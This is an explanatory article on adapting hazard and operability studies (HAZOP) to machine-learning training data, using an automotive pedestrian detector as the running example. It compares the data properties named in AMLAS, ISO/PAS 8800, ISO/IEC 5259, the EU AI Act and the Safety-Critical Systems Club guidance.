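# Guidewords and Parameters for Training Data, Labels and Data Pipelines

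## What counts as a deviation in training data?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way of looking for hazards in a design, usually before anyone builds it. A small team takes the design one section at a time and combines short prompts such as "no", "less" or "reverse" with the relevant quantities. The team asks what could cause each deviation from the plan and what would follow. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, developed the method in the 1960s for chemical plants, and engineers have since applied it to railways, medical devices, software and written procedures.

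Training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from, is a newer subject for the method. Faults in data are easy to miss because training on faulty data normally finishes without an error message. The running example is a pedestrian detector in a car. The software draws a box around every person it finds in each image from a forward-facing camera. If a box shows someone close ahead in the car's path, the car brakes automatically. A missed pedestrian can cause a collision, and a false detection can cause sudden braking in front of the traffic behind.

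### How a HAZOP works

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Under the standard, a study starts from the design intent, which is the range of behaviour that the designer wants or has specified. The team divides the system into nodes, such as a length of pipe or a step in a procedure, each small enough that someone can state its intent. Each node has parameters, such as flow, temperature or pressure. The standard uses the word "property", which Primatech, a process-safety firm, treats as equivalent to "parameter". The standard also counts data as a material that a node can handle, so its wording does not limit the method to fluids.

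The basic guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for time and order. Several groups have since proposed lists for data. A guideword combined with a parameter gives a deviation, so "less" and "flow" give too little flow. Some cells in the grid of pairs stay empty because the combination is meaningless, as with "reverse temperature". For each deviation that could realistically happen, the team records its causes, its consequences, any existing safeguard that prevents or detects it, and any action still needed.

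The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) include a filled-in worksheet for an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump sends the hot oil around a closed loop to the reboiler, a heat exchanger where the oil boils the kerosene. The table sets one row of that worksheet beside an invented row for the pedestrian detector.

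| | Refinery | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Hot-oil furnace, pump and pipework | Collection of images |
| Parameter | Flow of oil | Number of pedestrians seen at night |
| Guideword | Low (a variant of "less") | Less |
| Deviation | Too little oil circulates | Fewer night-time pedestrians than specified |
| Cause | The pump fails | The recording cars drove mostly in office hours |
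| Consequence | The reboiler loses heat, the controller calls for more gas, and the furnace overheats | The detector misses people at night and the car does not brake |
| Existing safeguard | None | None |
| Action | Fit a flow alarm that shuts off the furnace | Count pedestrians by lighting condition before training starts |

In the refinery, an automatic control makes the fault worse. When the pump stops, the column that the reboiler feeds cools, so the temperature controller opens the gas valve and the furnace burns harder under oil that no longer carries the heat away. In the same worksheet, the team judges low flow in the pipe that feeds waste kerosene to the column "Not a problem", because the reboiler and the controller can cope. The same guideword and parameter revealed a serious hazard at one node and none at another. An analyst should expect the same with data. Whether a shortage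 of images matters depends on what the images show and what the model does with them.

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, adapted the method to robots that work beside people and found two weaknesses that also apply to data. First, the whole study depends on the choice of parameters, and no systematic procedure exists for adapting guidewords to a new field. Chemical engineers agree that a pipe has a flow, a pressure and a temperature, but there is no agreed list of parameters for a folder of street photographs. Second, the workload grows quickly. For a single robot task, helping a patient to stand up, nine conditions and six guidewords gave 54 possible deviations.

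### The path of data into a model

Data reaches a model through a series of steps, each of which can serve as a node. During collection, cars with cameras drive chosen routes and store video, and a team may add simulated images of scenes too rare or dangerous to stage. During labelling, people or software draw a box around each pedestrian and note details such as how much of the body is out of sight. Preprocessing removes corrupt files and converts the rest to the size and format the model accepts. Augmentation creates extra examples by altering existing ones, such as by rotating an image or changing its brightness. Splitting divides the images into a training set, a development set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set that the developers hold back for the final measurement. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its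 boxes agree closely with the labels.

The order varies a little, and many teams split the data before augmenting it so that altered copies of one photograph do not end up on both sides of the split. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for driving data and organises them around ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It recommends HAZOP mainly for the early work of writing requirements and designing the dataset, and gives missing night-time pedestrians as an example of what HAZOP can find. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) had already treated collection, labelling and preprocessing as nodes, in a study of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock.

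What training does with the result takes a little notation. Write x for an image and y for its correct label, here the set of boxes. Some pairs of x and y turn up on the road all the time, such as an adult on a crossing at noon. Others are rare, such as a child at night beside a parked van. The distribution P(x, y) describes how often every possible pair occurs. Nobody can write it down in full. A dataset is a finite sample from it, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and training looks for weights that make the average penalty over that sample small:

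(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, and L is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The model's only information comes from the sample, its design and any earlier training. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) contrasts conventional software, in which engineers write the rules, with learned components, which infer their rules from data. If the data is biased, a learned component learns the bias.

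The distribution splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). P(x) is how often each scene occurs, and P(y | x) gives the right label for a given scene. A dataset with too few night images deviates from P(x). If annotators skipped every wheelchair user, the labels deviate from P(y | x).

A deviation in P(x) can also make a model's measured error rate misleading. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use its "operational profile". They rate a classifier by the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from that profile. Suppose that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 30% by night. If 2% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate is 1.58%. If 20% of the pedestrians on the road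 appear at night, the real miss rate is 6.8%.

### Defect, error, hazard and harm

Data defects, model errors, model hazards and harm are easy to confuse. A data defect is a deviation actually present in the dataset, such as a pedestrian without a bounding box. A model error is a wrong output, such as when a detector misses a person. A model hazard is behaviour that can lead to harm in the system that uses the model, such as when the detector misses a person in the car's path for so long that the car brakes too late. Harm is the resulting injury.

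Any step in that chain may fail to follow from the one before. One missing box among tens of thousands may leave the trained model practically unchanged. If the detector misses a person in one frame but finds them in the next, a fraction of a second later, the miss matters little. Missing a person on the far pavement creates no hazard, and even when a miss is hazardous, the driver may brake in time. The later steps can also occur without any fault in the training data, for example when mud on the lens blinds the detector.

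Published definitions differ on where in this chain the word "hazard" belongs. The glossary in the worked example from the New South Wales Department of Planning defines a hazard as any deviation that could cause damage or injury, so a shortage of night images is already a hazard. Qi and colleagues call deviations found in the data and training steps "latent hazards", because no hardware moves at that stage and nothing there can lead directly to an accident. "Latent hazard" is the better term for data, since a dataset can cause injury or damage only once a model trained on it controls something.

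Their worksheet, however, shows how easily an analysis can stop partway. It lists "low prediction accuracy" as the consequence both of a "wrong label" and of labels that annotators could not assign because the data was incomplete. Accuracy is an average over errors, so it doesn't show whether the errors involve people in front of the car or people two streets away, which matters for a braking system. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability claims, which concern failures of any kind, from safety claims, which concern only failures that affect safety.

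### Less than what?

"Less flow" means something in the refinery because an engineer chose a flow rate and set a valve to it. IEC calls the design intent the baseline for the examination, and the value of a study depends on having a complete and accurate description of the design. Many datasets have no such written description, so there is no baseline for deciding whether they contain less of something than intended.

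The best evidence on why training data may lack a prior specification comes from the Swedish car industry. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at three carmakers, one supplier and one annotation company, then checked the findings at a workshop with 25 participants. Carmakers and suppliers had trouble telling each other what data and labels they needed. They lacked common measures of how varied a dataset is, the selection of data was often opaque, and annotators worked without clear guidelines and labelled inconsistently. Teams also tended to arrive at the right dataset by trial. They trained a model, saw where its outputs were uncertain, and selected more data of that sort. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it leaves no prior specification from which the data could deviate.

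*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports the same difficulty with specifying data and labels. It appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation. It also reports that practitioners often rely instead on scenarios and on a description of the operating domain, the conditions in which the finished system is meant to work. Neither paper estimates what share of datasets lacks a specification.

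Requirements for data can be written down. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues is a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all of them fully annotated. A set of 9,000 images fails this requirement, which is a deviation under the guideword "less". A set of 11,000 images in which only 9,500 are annotated also fails, under "part of". But 10,000 annotated photographs of one street on one sunny afternoon would pass. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore want each requirement traced back to the operating domain and to what the AI system must do.

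Another of their sample requirements limits the annotated pedestrians in the dataset to people who are at most 70% hidden. Annotating a person who is 80% hidden behind a parked van deviates from this requirement, so a conforming dataset leaves that person out. If the car must brake for people stepping out from behind vans, the requirement is at fault. A HAZOP looks for departures from the intent. IEC places checking the intent itself outside the study, although the study leader is supposed to make sure the intent is sound before work begins.

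Here is an example of a design intent for the pedestrian detector's data. The figures are illustrative, and a full data specification would need far more detail. Images come from the same type of forward camera that the car uses, on urban and rural roads with speed limits up to 60 km/h, by day, at dusk and at night, in dry weather, rain and snow. They show adults and children, on foot and in wheelchairs, at distances of 5 to 60 metres, in the open and partly behind other objects. At least a quarter of the pedestrians appear at night. Every pedestrian 30 or more pixels tall has one box, which encloses the person but not anything they are pushing. No stretch of road appears in both the training set and the test set. No image is more than three years old, and images go through the same processing for training as in the car.

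### One record or the whole dataset

Some deviations from this intent are visible in a single record. If a box encloses a pushchair as well as the parent, anyone who knows the labelling rule can see the fault by opening that image. Random sampling works well for finding such faults. If one image in fifty has a bad box, a reviewer who opens 500 images at random will see about ten.

A deviation can belong to a collection even when every record in it is good. A reviewer could open every image in a daylight-only dataset and find each photograph sharp and each box correct. The reviewer would find the deviation only by counting the night scenes and comparing the number with the intended share. Leakage, in which training or test data contains information that would not be available in real use, can be just as hard to see in individual records. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of consecutive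 video frames placed on opposite sides of the train-test split. Both frames are good records, but the test set now contains a near-copy of a training frame, so the score is too high.

Labelling faults can occur at either level. One forgotten box is a fault in one record. If annotators consistently leave out wheelchair users, each omission is visible in its own image, but the pattern appears only when someone groups the omissions together, and it does far more damage to what the model learns. Inconsistency between annotators is even harder to see. If the guidelines don't cover umbrellas, one annotator may include them in the box and another may not, and neither label is wrong on its own.

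A team can therefore look for record-level deviations by inspecting records, but it needs totals, comparisons between subsets, and the metadata needed to compute them to look for dataset-level deviations. If the recording cars did not store the time of day, nobody can count the night-time pedestrians without going back through the images, and the action in the table above cannot begin until someone has labelled the lighting.

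## Which data properties do safety standards and assurance guidance ask for?

Several published documents list the properties that a data specification should cover, and each property is a candidate parameter for a guideword. Guidance from the University of York and ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification for carmakers, are both voluntary, while Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is law for the systems it covers. The documents also use some of the same words for different things, which causes confusion when those words are combined with guidewords.

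### Four properties from York

The York guidance is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It helps developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its four data properties are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They come from an earlier survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019).

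In the survey, data is relevant if it matches what the system must do and where it must do it. A dataset of German road signs is not relevant to a car meant for British roads. Completeness concerns how the samples are spread across the domain, including combinations of features. A pedestrian dataset that contains both children and night scenes is still incomplete if no child appears at night. Accuracy covers sensor errors, labelling errors and faults in the software that collects or processes the data. Balance concerns the proportions of classes and features within the dataset.

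Completeness and balance are easy to confuse because both depend on how many samples of each kind the dataset contains. Ashmore and colleagues describe balance as an internal view of the dataset and completeness as an external one. A dataset with equal numbers of adults and children is balanced even if every photograph shows the same car park. Judging whether it is complete requires comparing it with the roads where the car will drive.

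The comparison also needs a limit on which inputs it covers. The survey separates the inputs a model should expect in normal operation from those it might receive after a failure elsewhere in the system and those an attacker might construct. For example, a fly on the lens is part of normal operation, but a cracked lens is a failure. The design intent set out earlier for the pedestrian detector describes only normal operation, so a dataset with no cracked-lens images conforms to it. If the car has no other way to detect a cracked lens, the specification needs to cover those images too.

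Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, turned the four properties into a procedure that starts from hazards. The developer works out how the learned component could contribute to a hazard of the whole system and gives the component a safety requirement to control that contribution. In one example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The developer then restates the requirement in terms that a model can meet, such as locating every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres.

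That number leads to a requirement on the labels. A pedestrian appears in an image as a patch of pixels, so annotators need a rule for which part of the patch counts as the person's position. Under the guidance, it is the edge of the person closest to the roadway. If annotators deviate from this rule by marking the middle of the body, the model learns to place people slightly farther from the road than they are.

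A relevance requirement might specify a camera position like the one on the car, which excludes aerial views. A completeness requirement might list the lighting conditions the images must cover, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting in towns. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a dataset with equal numbers in each class can still be unbalanced in some other feature. They cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for patients of both sexes.

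The evidence consists mainly of a justification report explaining why the data requirements are sufficient, a log of the decisions made during collection, preprocessing and augmentation, and validation results showing how far the data meets the requirements. Any discrepancy between the data and the requirements needs a written justification. For example, JAAD, an open dataset of pedestrians filmed from cars, has detailed labels and people in many poses but only a limited range of crossing types, so a developer who uses it may have to explain why that range is enough. The guidance states that good data cannot guarantee a safe model, so the evidence has to support the claim that the data makes it possible to develop one.

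### ISO/PAS 8800 and its dataset lifecycle

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is something ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, can issue faster than a full standard. The first edition, from December 2024, is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered a project for the general requirements of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. It has also registered one for the series' shared vocabulary.

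The specification gives nine safety properties for datasets, which Abbaspour and colleagues list as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence rules out leakage between the training and test sets, such as that caused by splitting video sequences, as described earlier. Collecting all the data on the same streets in the same weather can also violate independence. Balance and relevance are not on the list, but developers may add properties that suit their application.

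The dataset lifecycle has six phases. Developers write the dataset requirements, design the dataset, and implement it by collecting and labelling data. They then verify that the dataset meets the written requirements, validate that it suits its intended use, and maintain it once the system is in service. The earlier set of 10,000 photographs of a single street would pass verification but should fail validation.

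Safety analysis runs alongside the first three phases. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British Standards Institution, that the specification requires the developer to look for insufficiencies in the dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures, and each requirement must trace to the AI safety requirements. These elements are close to the deviation, cause, consequence and action columns of a HAZOP worksheet.

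Hawkins's worked example is a road sign detector, and the hazard is a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. A vehicle-level analysis sets a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which leads to a requirement that the detector correctly find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The developer translates this requirement, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This metric combines how well a model finds objects and how well it places boxes around them. The model must keep that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The example then gives five data requirements, grouped under AMLAS's four headings rather than the specification's nine. Hawkins is the lead author of AMLAS, so the example is good evidence that the two documents can be used together,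 but weak evidence that other developers would combine them this way.

The checks in the example show how much interpretation a plain requirement can need. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, all from Germany, which was the York survey's example of irrelevant data for British roads. The developer removes the signs that do not apply in Britain. This meets the requirement that every sign in the images be British, but the dataset still lacks British signs that are not used in Germany. Another requirement is to have equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. To even out the numbers, the developer merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards some speed-limit signs. The merged class is large enough, but the model can no longer tell those warnings apart. That may be harmless if the car responds to all of them in the same way.

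### Where the link to a hazard stops

Both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 connect data to hazards through safety requirements. Neither lists which data flaws lead to which hazards, such as low coverage of night scenes leading to a collision, so each project has to work out the connections itself. ISO/PAS 8800 also starts from hazards that have already been identified. According to its introduction, hazard analysis and risk analysis are outside its scope and belong to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform poorly without any malfunction.

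Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. They argue that the existing standards do not explain how to do that for a system that lets the driver look away from the road. Their framework supported the approval of BMW's first such system. They see less difficulty where a driver supervises the car and can take over, as with the emergency braking in the running example.

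A safety analysis can also end without any requirements on the training data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hands-off driving feature meant for motorways. The hazard is that the software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers to take over the steering. From this hazard and related analyses, the paper derives nine requirements, with numbers for accuracy, sensor faults, calibration and map updates. None of them specifies the training data, although the paper stresses that every AI safety requirement should have a two-way link to dataset requirements. A HAZOP of the data would have to start by establishing that link.

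### General measures and European law

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. Part 2, which contains the measures, came out in November 2024, and European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in May 2025 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning* (2025). Part 2 has 23 quality characteristics. Some, such as accuracy, consistency and availability, apply to any database. An additional group of nine includes balance, diversity, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness.

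Most of the measures are ratios. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) expresses a score as X = A/B, where B is the number of items that a requirement applies to and A is the number that meet it. If 10,000 pedestrians need a box and 9,400 have one, label completeness is 0.94. The standard applies to any organisation with its own data quality objectives, so the score is not tied to a particular hazard. Whether 0.94 is good enough depends on which 600 pedestrians have no box.

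Article 10 of the AI Act covers the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems. As Jung and colleagues summarise it, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties do not cover the pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves cars to EU vehicle-approval law. However, future vehicle rules on AI must take the Act's requirements into account, so the Act may still affect carmakers indirectly.

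### Aviation, medicine and shipping

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under it, applicants write data quality requirements that cover, among other things, relevance to the intended use, the annotation process, accuracy, traceability, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. EASA defines a complete dataset as one that sufficiently covers the operating domain, and a representative dataset as one whose key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the inputs the system will receive.

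ISO/TS 24971-2 gives guidance on applying ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. Work under ISO 14971 starts by identifying hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone, so a data defect enters the analysis as a possible cause of a hazardous situation, as it does in a HAZOP. In shipping, the classification society Bureau Veritas issued a guidance note, NI692, in October 2025. The data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2026) is not tied to one industry and has its own list of properties.

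The table compares the properties that five of these documents name. A dash means the document does not name the property, though it may cover the subject in another way. For example, AMLAS does not list independence as a property, but it requires a verification set that the developers have not seen.

| Property | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | EASA | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
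| Relevance | Yes | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Coverage | Coverage and filled fields | Mostly filled fields | Coverage | Yes, but undefined |
| Representativeness | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Sufficiently" |
| Balance | Yes | — | Yes | — | — |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes, and correctness | Yes | Yes | "Free of errors" |
| Independence of datasets | — | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Age | — | Temporality | Currentness, timeliness | — | — |

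### Two meanings of "completeness"

Every document in the table includes completeness, but the word has two meanings. Field completeness means that no record has missing values, and coverage means that every condition in the operating domain appears in the data.

A dataset can have complete fields but poor coverage, or the reverse. Suppose a team collects 10,000 daytime images and fills in every label and field. Field completeness is 100%, but there are no night scenes. Another team covers every condition in the specification but has poor field completeness because it forgot to record the weather for a tenth of its images. The first team has to send cars out after dark, while the second has to go back through images it already has. If a worksheet has a row for "less completeness", two members of the HAZOP team could agree that the row is closed while thinking of different faults.

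ISO/PAS 8800 combines the meanings in a single property, completeness. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires filled data elements, including metadata, and coverage of the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances to the data. By contrast, four of the five completeness measures in ISO/IEC 5259-2 count missing values, features, records or labels. The fifth, "value occurrence completeness", compares how often each value appears with how often it should, so it can detect a shortage of night scenes if someone has recorded the lighting and set an expected number.

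The ambiguity could matter in practice under the AI Act, which does not define "complete". Jung and colleagues cite Article 10 as one reason for automating data quality checks, and most of the completeness checks in their software count empty cells. A developer could run these checks on the daytime dataset, get a perfect score because no cells are empty, and offer it as evidence of completeness even though half of the day is missing from the data.

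Other terms also vary in meaning between documents. In Hawkins's road-sign example, images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera, which refers to the camera's type and mounting, not how often each scene occurs. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a systematic review, puts coverage under representativeness, while EASA keeps them separate. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) counts more than 38 quality characteristics in existing frameworks, with no common system for defining them. An analyst is safer listing "field completeness" and "coverage" as separate parameters than copying either standard's heading into the worksheet.

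### Representativeness against balance

A representative dataset has the same distribution as the operating domain, while a balanced one has proportions someone has chosen. These two properties conflict whenever dangerous cases are rare.

Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle at night. A representative dataset of 20,000 pedestrians contains about 20 such children. If the developer decides that the model needs 1,000 of them, they make up 5% of the dataset, 50 times their natural share. Including 1,000 while keeping the natural proportions would take a dataset of a million pedestrians. Few teams could afford to label that many, and most would be adults in daylight.

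The METRIC framework contains this conflict under a single heading, representativeness. That heading includes "target class balance", defined as the extent to which classes have similar size. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, a dataset with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients scores well on class balance but differs greatly from the population.

One solution is to set different proportions for different datasets. In the road-sign example, Hawkins wants development data with equal numbers in each class, so that the model is trained on enough examples of the rare ones. Hawkins does not want class balance in the verification data, which has extra images at the extremes of each condition and in combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. These extra images are good for finding weaknesses. But neither dataset matches the frequencies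 of ordinary driving, so an error rate measured on either one can mislead in the same way as the earlier day and night figures.

Developers can correct for this if they know how common each kind of case is. Divide the pedestrians into groups, and let pᵍ be the share of group g on the road and mᵍ the share of that group that the detector misses in the test. The expected miss rate on the road is:

Σ pᵍ · mᵍ

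Suppose the detector misses 40% of the children who step out at night and 1% of everyone else. Its raw miss rate is 2.95% in a test set where those children are 5% of the pedestrians, but its expected miss rate on the road, where they are 0.1%, is 1.04%.

Over-sampling the rare group makes the estimate of its miss rate far more precise. With 20 children in the test, the standard error on a 40% miss rate is about 11 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.5. For a braking system, the 40% is also more important than the 1.04% average, which would hide it. The correction works only for groups that someone thought to define, and it needs an outside estimate of how common they are. The test cases must also be typical of their group, which a thousand staged images of the same child actor would not be.

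In a guideword study, "more" and "less" therefore need a target share for each dataset. A training set with 50 times the natural share of children at night meets a balance requirement but deviates from a representativeness requirement. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data alike to be "sufficiently representative". "Sufficiently" seems to allow deliberate over-sampling, but the article gives no figure for how much.

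### What can be measured

Jung and colleagues sorted the measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and an older standard, ISO/IEC 25024, by what a computer needs to calculate them. Some need only the dataset. These include missing values, missing labels, the number of images per category, and image brightness and resolution. Others also need a parameter or a trusted reference. Accuracy needs correct values for comparison, and currentness needs a limit on the data's age. The rest, including representativeness, need an expert's opinion.

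They then tested 20 of the measures, most of them on a 1,000-row table of hospital data that researchers often use to study data cleaning. They corrupted the table in six ways and recorded how the scores changed. The score for filled values fell by 0.49 when half the cells in the affected columns were empty, but did not change when they inserted typing errors or swapped values within a column. The score for valid entries fell by 0.49 with typing errors but by only 0.004 with swaps, because a swapped value is still a valid entry. In pedestrian data, the equivalent is an adult labelled "child". A language model that checked each value against the rest of its row detected the swaps.

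Two other results show why it is necessary to know how a score works before interpreting it. The measure of value occurrence changed under all six kinds of corruption, so a low score shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the deviation. The score for "risk of data inconsistency" improved as typing errors and outliers increased, because the measure counts repeated values as a fault and errors create new, unique values. It suits identity numbers but not a column of categories. The experiment used a table of text and numbers, so it gives no direct evidence about images or bounding boxes.

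Assessing coverage takes both measurement and judgement. Once someone has listed the conditions that matter, a computer can count the images in each combination. An example in AMLAS combines 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will leave some combinations empty, and want the developer to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. The six conditions in Hawkins's later example have 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes of sign, which is more than the roughly 52,000 images in the dataset. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so a person must decide which ones to exclude.

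Counting the conditions covered cannot show that the list of conditions was right. If nobody thought of low sun on a wet road, the grid has no cell for it and coverage can still reach 100%. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues described measuring completeness against the operating domain as an open challenge, and the larger grids in later examples do not solve it.

Representativeness is similar. Software can compare the share of night scenes in a dataset with the share in a reference sample and report the distance between them. ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists a measure of this kind under consistency. People still have to choose which characteristics to compare and which reference sample to use for the road, and the result can depend on those choices. For example, a dataset may match British driving as a whole but be far from representative of the school run in one town.

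Even accuracy can depend on how the specification defines the labels. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. As with the earlier question of umbrellas, the specification has to define the correct label before anyone can count labelling errors.

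## Which guidewords and parameters have been proposed for data?

The published lists of guidewords for data differ greatly in length. The longest comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network. Version 3.7 of its *Data Safety Guidance* (SCSC, 2025) lists 132 pairs of a property and a guideword. Qi and colleagues redefine three traditional guidewords and add five in their study of an underwater vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest only three guidewords for driving datasets.

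### The Safety-Critical Systems Club's list

The Club's guidance covers every kind of data connected with a safety-related system, from requirements and staff training records to maintenance logs and accident evidence. It divides this data into 25 categories, one of which is training data for machine learning, and gives one list of 23 properties for all of them. A hazard typically arises when data loses one of these properties, and what counts as a loss depends on the intended use. The table groups properties that have the same guidewords.

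| Properties | Guidewords | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, format, sequencing, history | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple | 16 |
| Completeness, accuracy, resolution | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, insufficient | 15 |
| Fidelity, priority, accessibility | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late | 18 |
| Consistency, traceability, verifiability, intended destination or usage | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence | 28 |
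| Continuity | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, late, loss of sequence | 5 |
| Timeliness | Loss, partial loss | 2 |
| Availability | Loss, partial loss, multiple, too early, too late | 5 |
| Suppression | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little | 7 |
| Lifetime | Loss, incorrect, multiple, too early, too late, loss of sequence | 6 |
| Disposability | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late | 5 |
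| Goldilocks | Loss, partial loss, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little, spurious | 8 |
| Analysability | Loss, partial loss, loss of sequence, loss of tooling, incorrect, too much, too little | 7 |
| Explainability | Loss, partial loss, loss of sequence, loss of skills, loss of tooling, incorrect, too early, too late, too much, too little | 10 |

An appendix repeats the list in more detail but leaves out "too early" and "too late" for explainability, which brings the total to 130.

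In the SCSC list, fidelity is how well the data matches the real thing it describes. Suppression means that nobody should use the data again, as with images that a team has withdrawn because of bad labels. "Goldilocks" means neither too much data nor too little. SCSC defines accuracy as having enough detail for the intended use, and integrity as being correct, true and unaltered. An adult labelled "child" is therefore a loss of integrity under SCSC's definitions, but a loss of accuracy under AMLAS.

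Version 4.0, from February 2026, splits the guidance into three volumes. The first, SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), sets out what an organisation needs to do to claim conformance and now contains the properties. It adds a 24th property, clarity, for cases where the people who need data don't know that it exists or where to find it. An example would be a folder of snow scenes that another department recorded and the pedestrian team has never heard of. The practical advice is in SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026). Version 4.0 also requires an analysis of how failures in key data properties could lead to safety risks, but SCSC notes that the method for this needs further work. The total of 132 pairs applies only to version 3.7.

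Half of the 132 pairs use "loss", "partial loss" or "incorrect", because most of the Club's properties are good qualities. Flow in a pipe is a quantity, and too much or too little of it can be dangerous. Too much integrity is not a concern, so the guidewords can only describe different ways of losing it. The tables describe the properties but do not define the guidewords, and it is unclear how "incorrect integrity" differs from "loss of integrity", or what "multiple completeness" would mean. Resolution works better because it is a quantity. "Insufficient resolution" describes images too coarse to show a distant child, and "multiple resolution" could describe a dataset from several models of camera.

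### From data issues to lost properties

SCSC also lists 17 issues that can cause data problems and marks the properties each one could damage. "Defaulting", for example, means that a preset value stays in place and looks like a real one. On a Qantas Boeing 737 in 2014, default settings recorded children as adults. The aircraft's calculated weight and balance were wrong, and it exceeded its take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. An annotation tool that offers "adult" as the default could put the same error into pedestrian labels.

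"Aliasing" occurs when several things end up in one record, such as one box around two people walking side by side. "Disassociation" is the opposite, such as two boxes around one person. "Biasing" is a systematic inaccuracy that comes from how people create, collect, handle or interpret data. One of the Club's examples is unrealistic synthetic data for training self-driving cars.

Three of the issues could damage all 23 properties: incompleteness, falsification and transformation (filtering, converting or combining data). These entries are defensible because altering data can spoil almost any of its properties, but they do not help a team decide where to look first. The entry for "volume", which concerns datasets too large to manage, covers only four properties.

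The Club's collection of 38 accidents and incidents uses a narrower range of properties. The cases run from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where the French underestimated the English longbow, to a spreadsheet that cut off Covid-19 test results after 65,536 records in 2020. The spreadsheet fault is a clear case of transformation, but the Club links it only to integrity, completeness, timeliness, availability and fidelity. No case is linked to more than seven properties. Integrity appears in 21 cases, while priority, sequencing, accessibility, disposability, Goldilocks, analysability and explainability appear in none.

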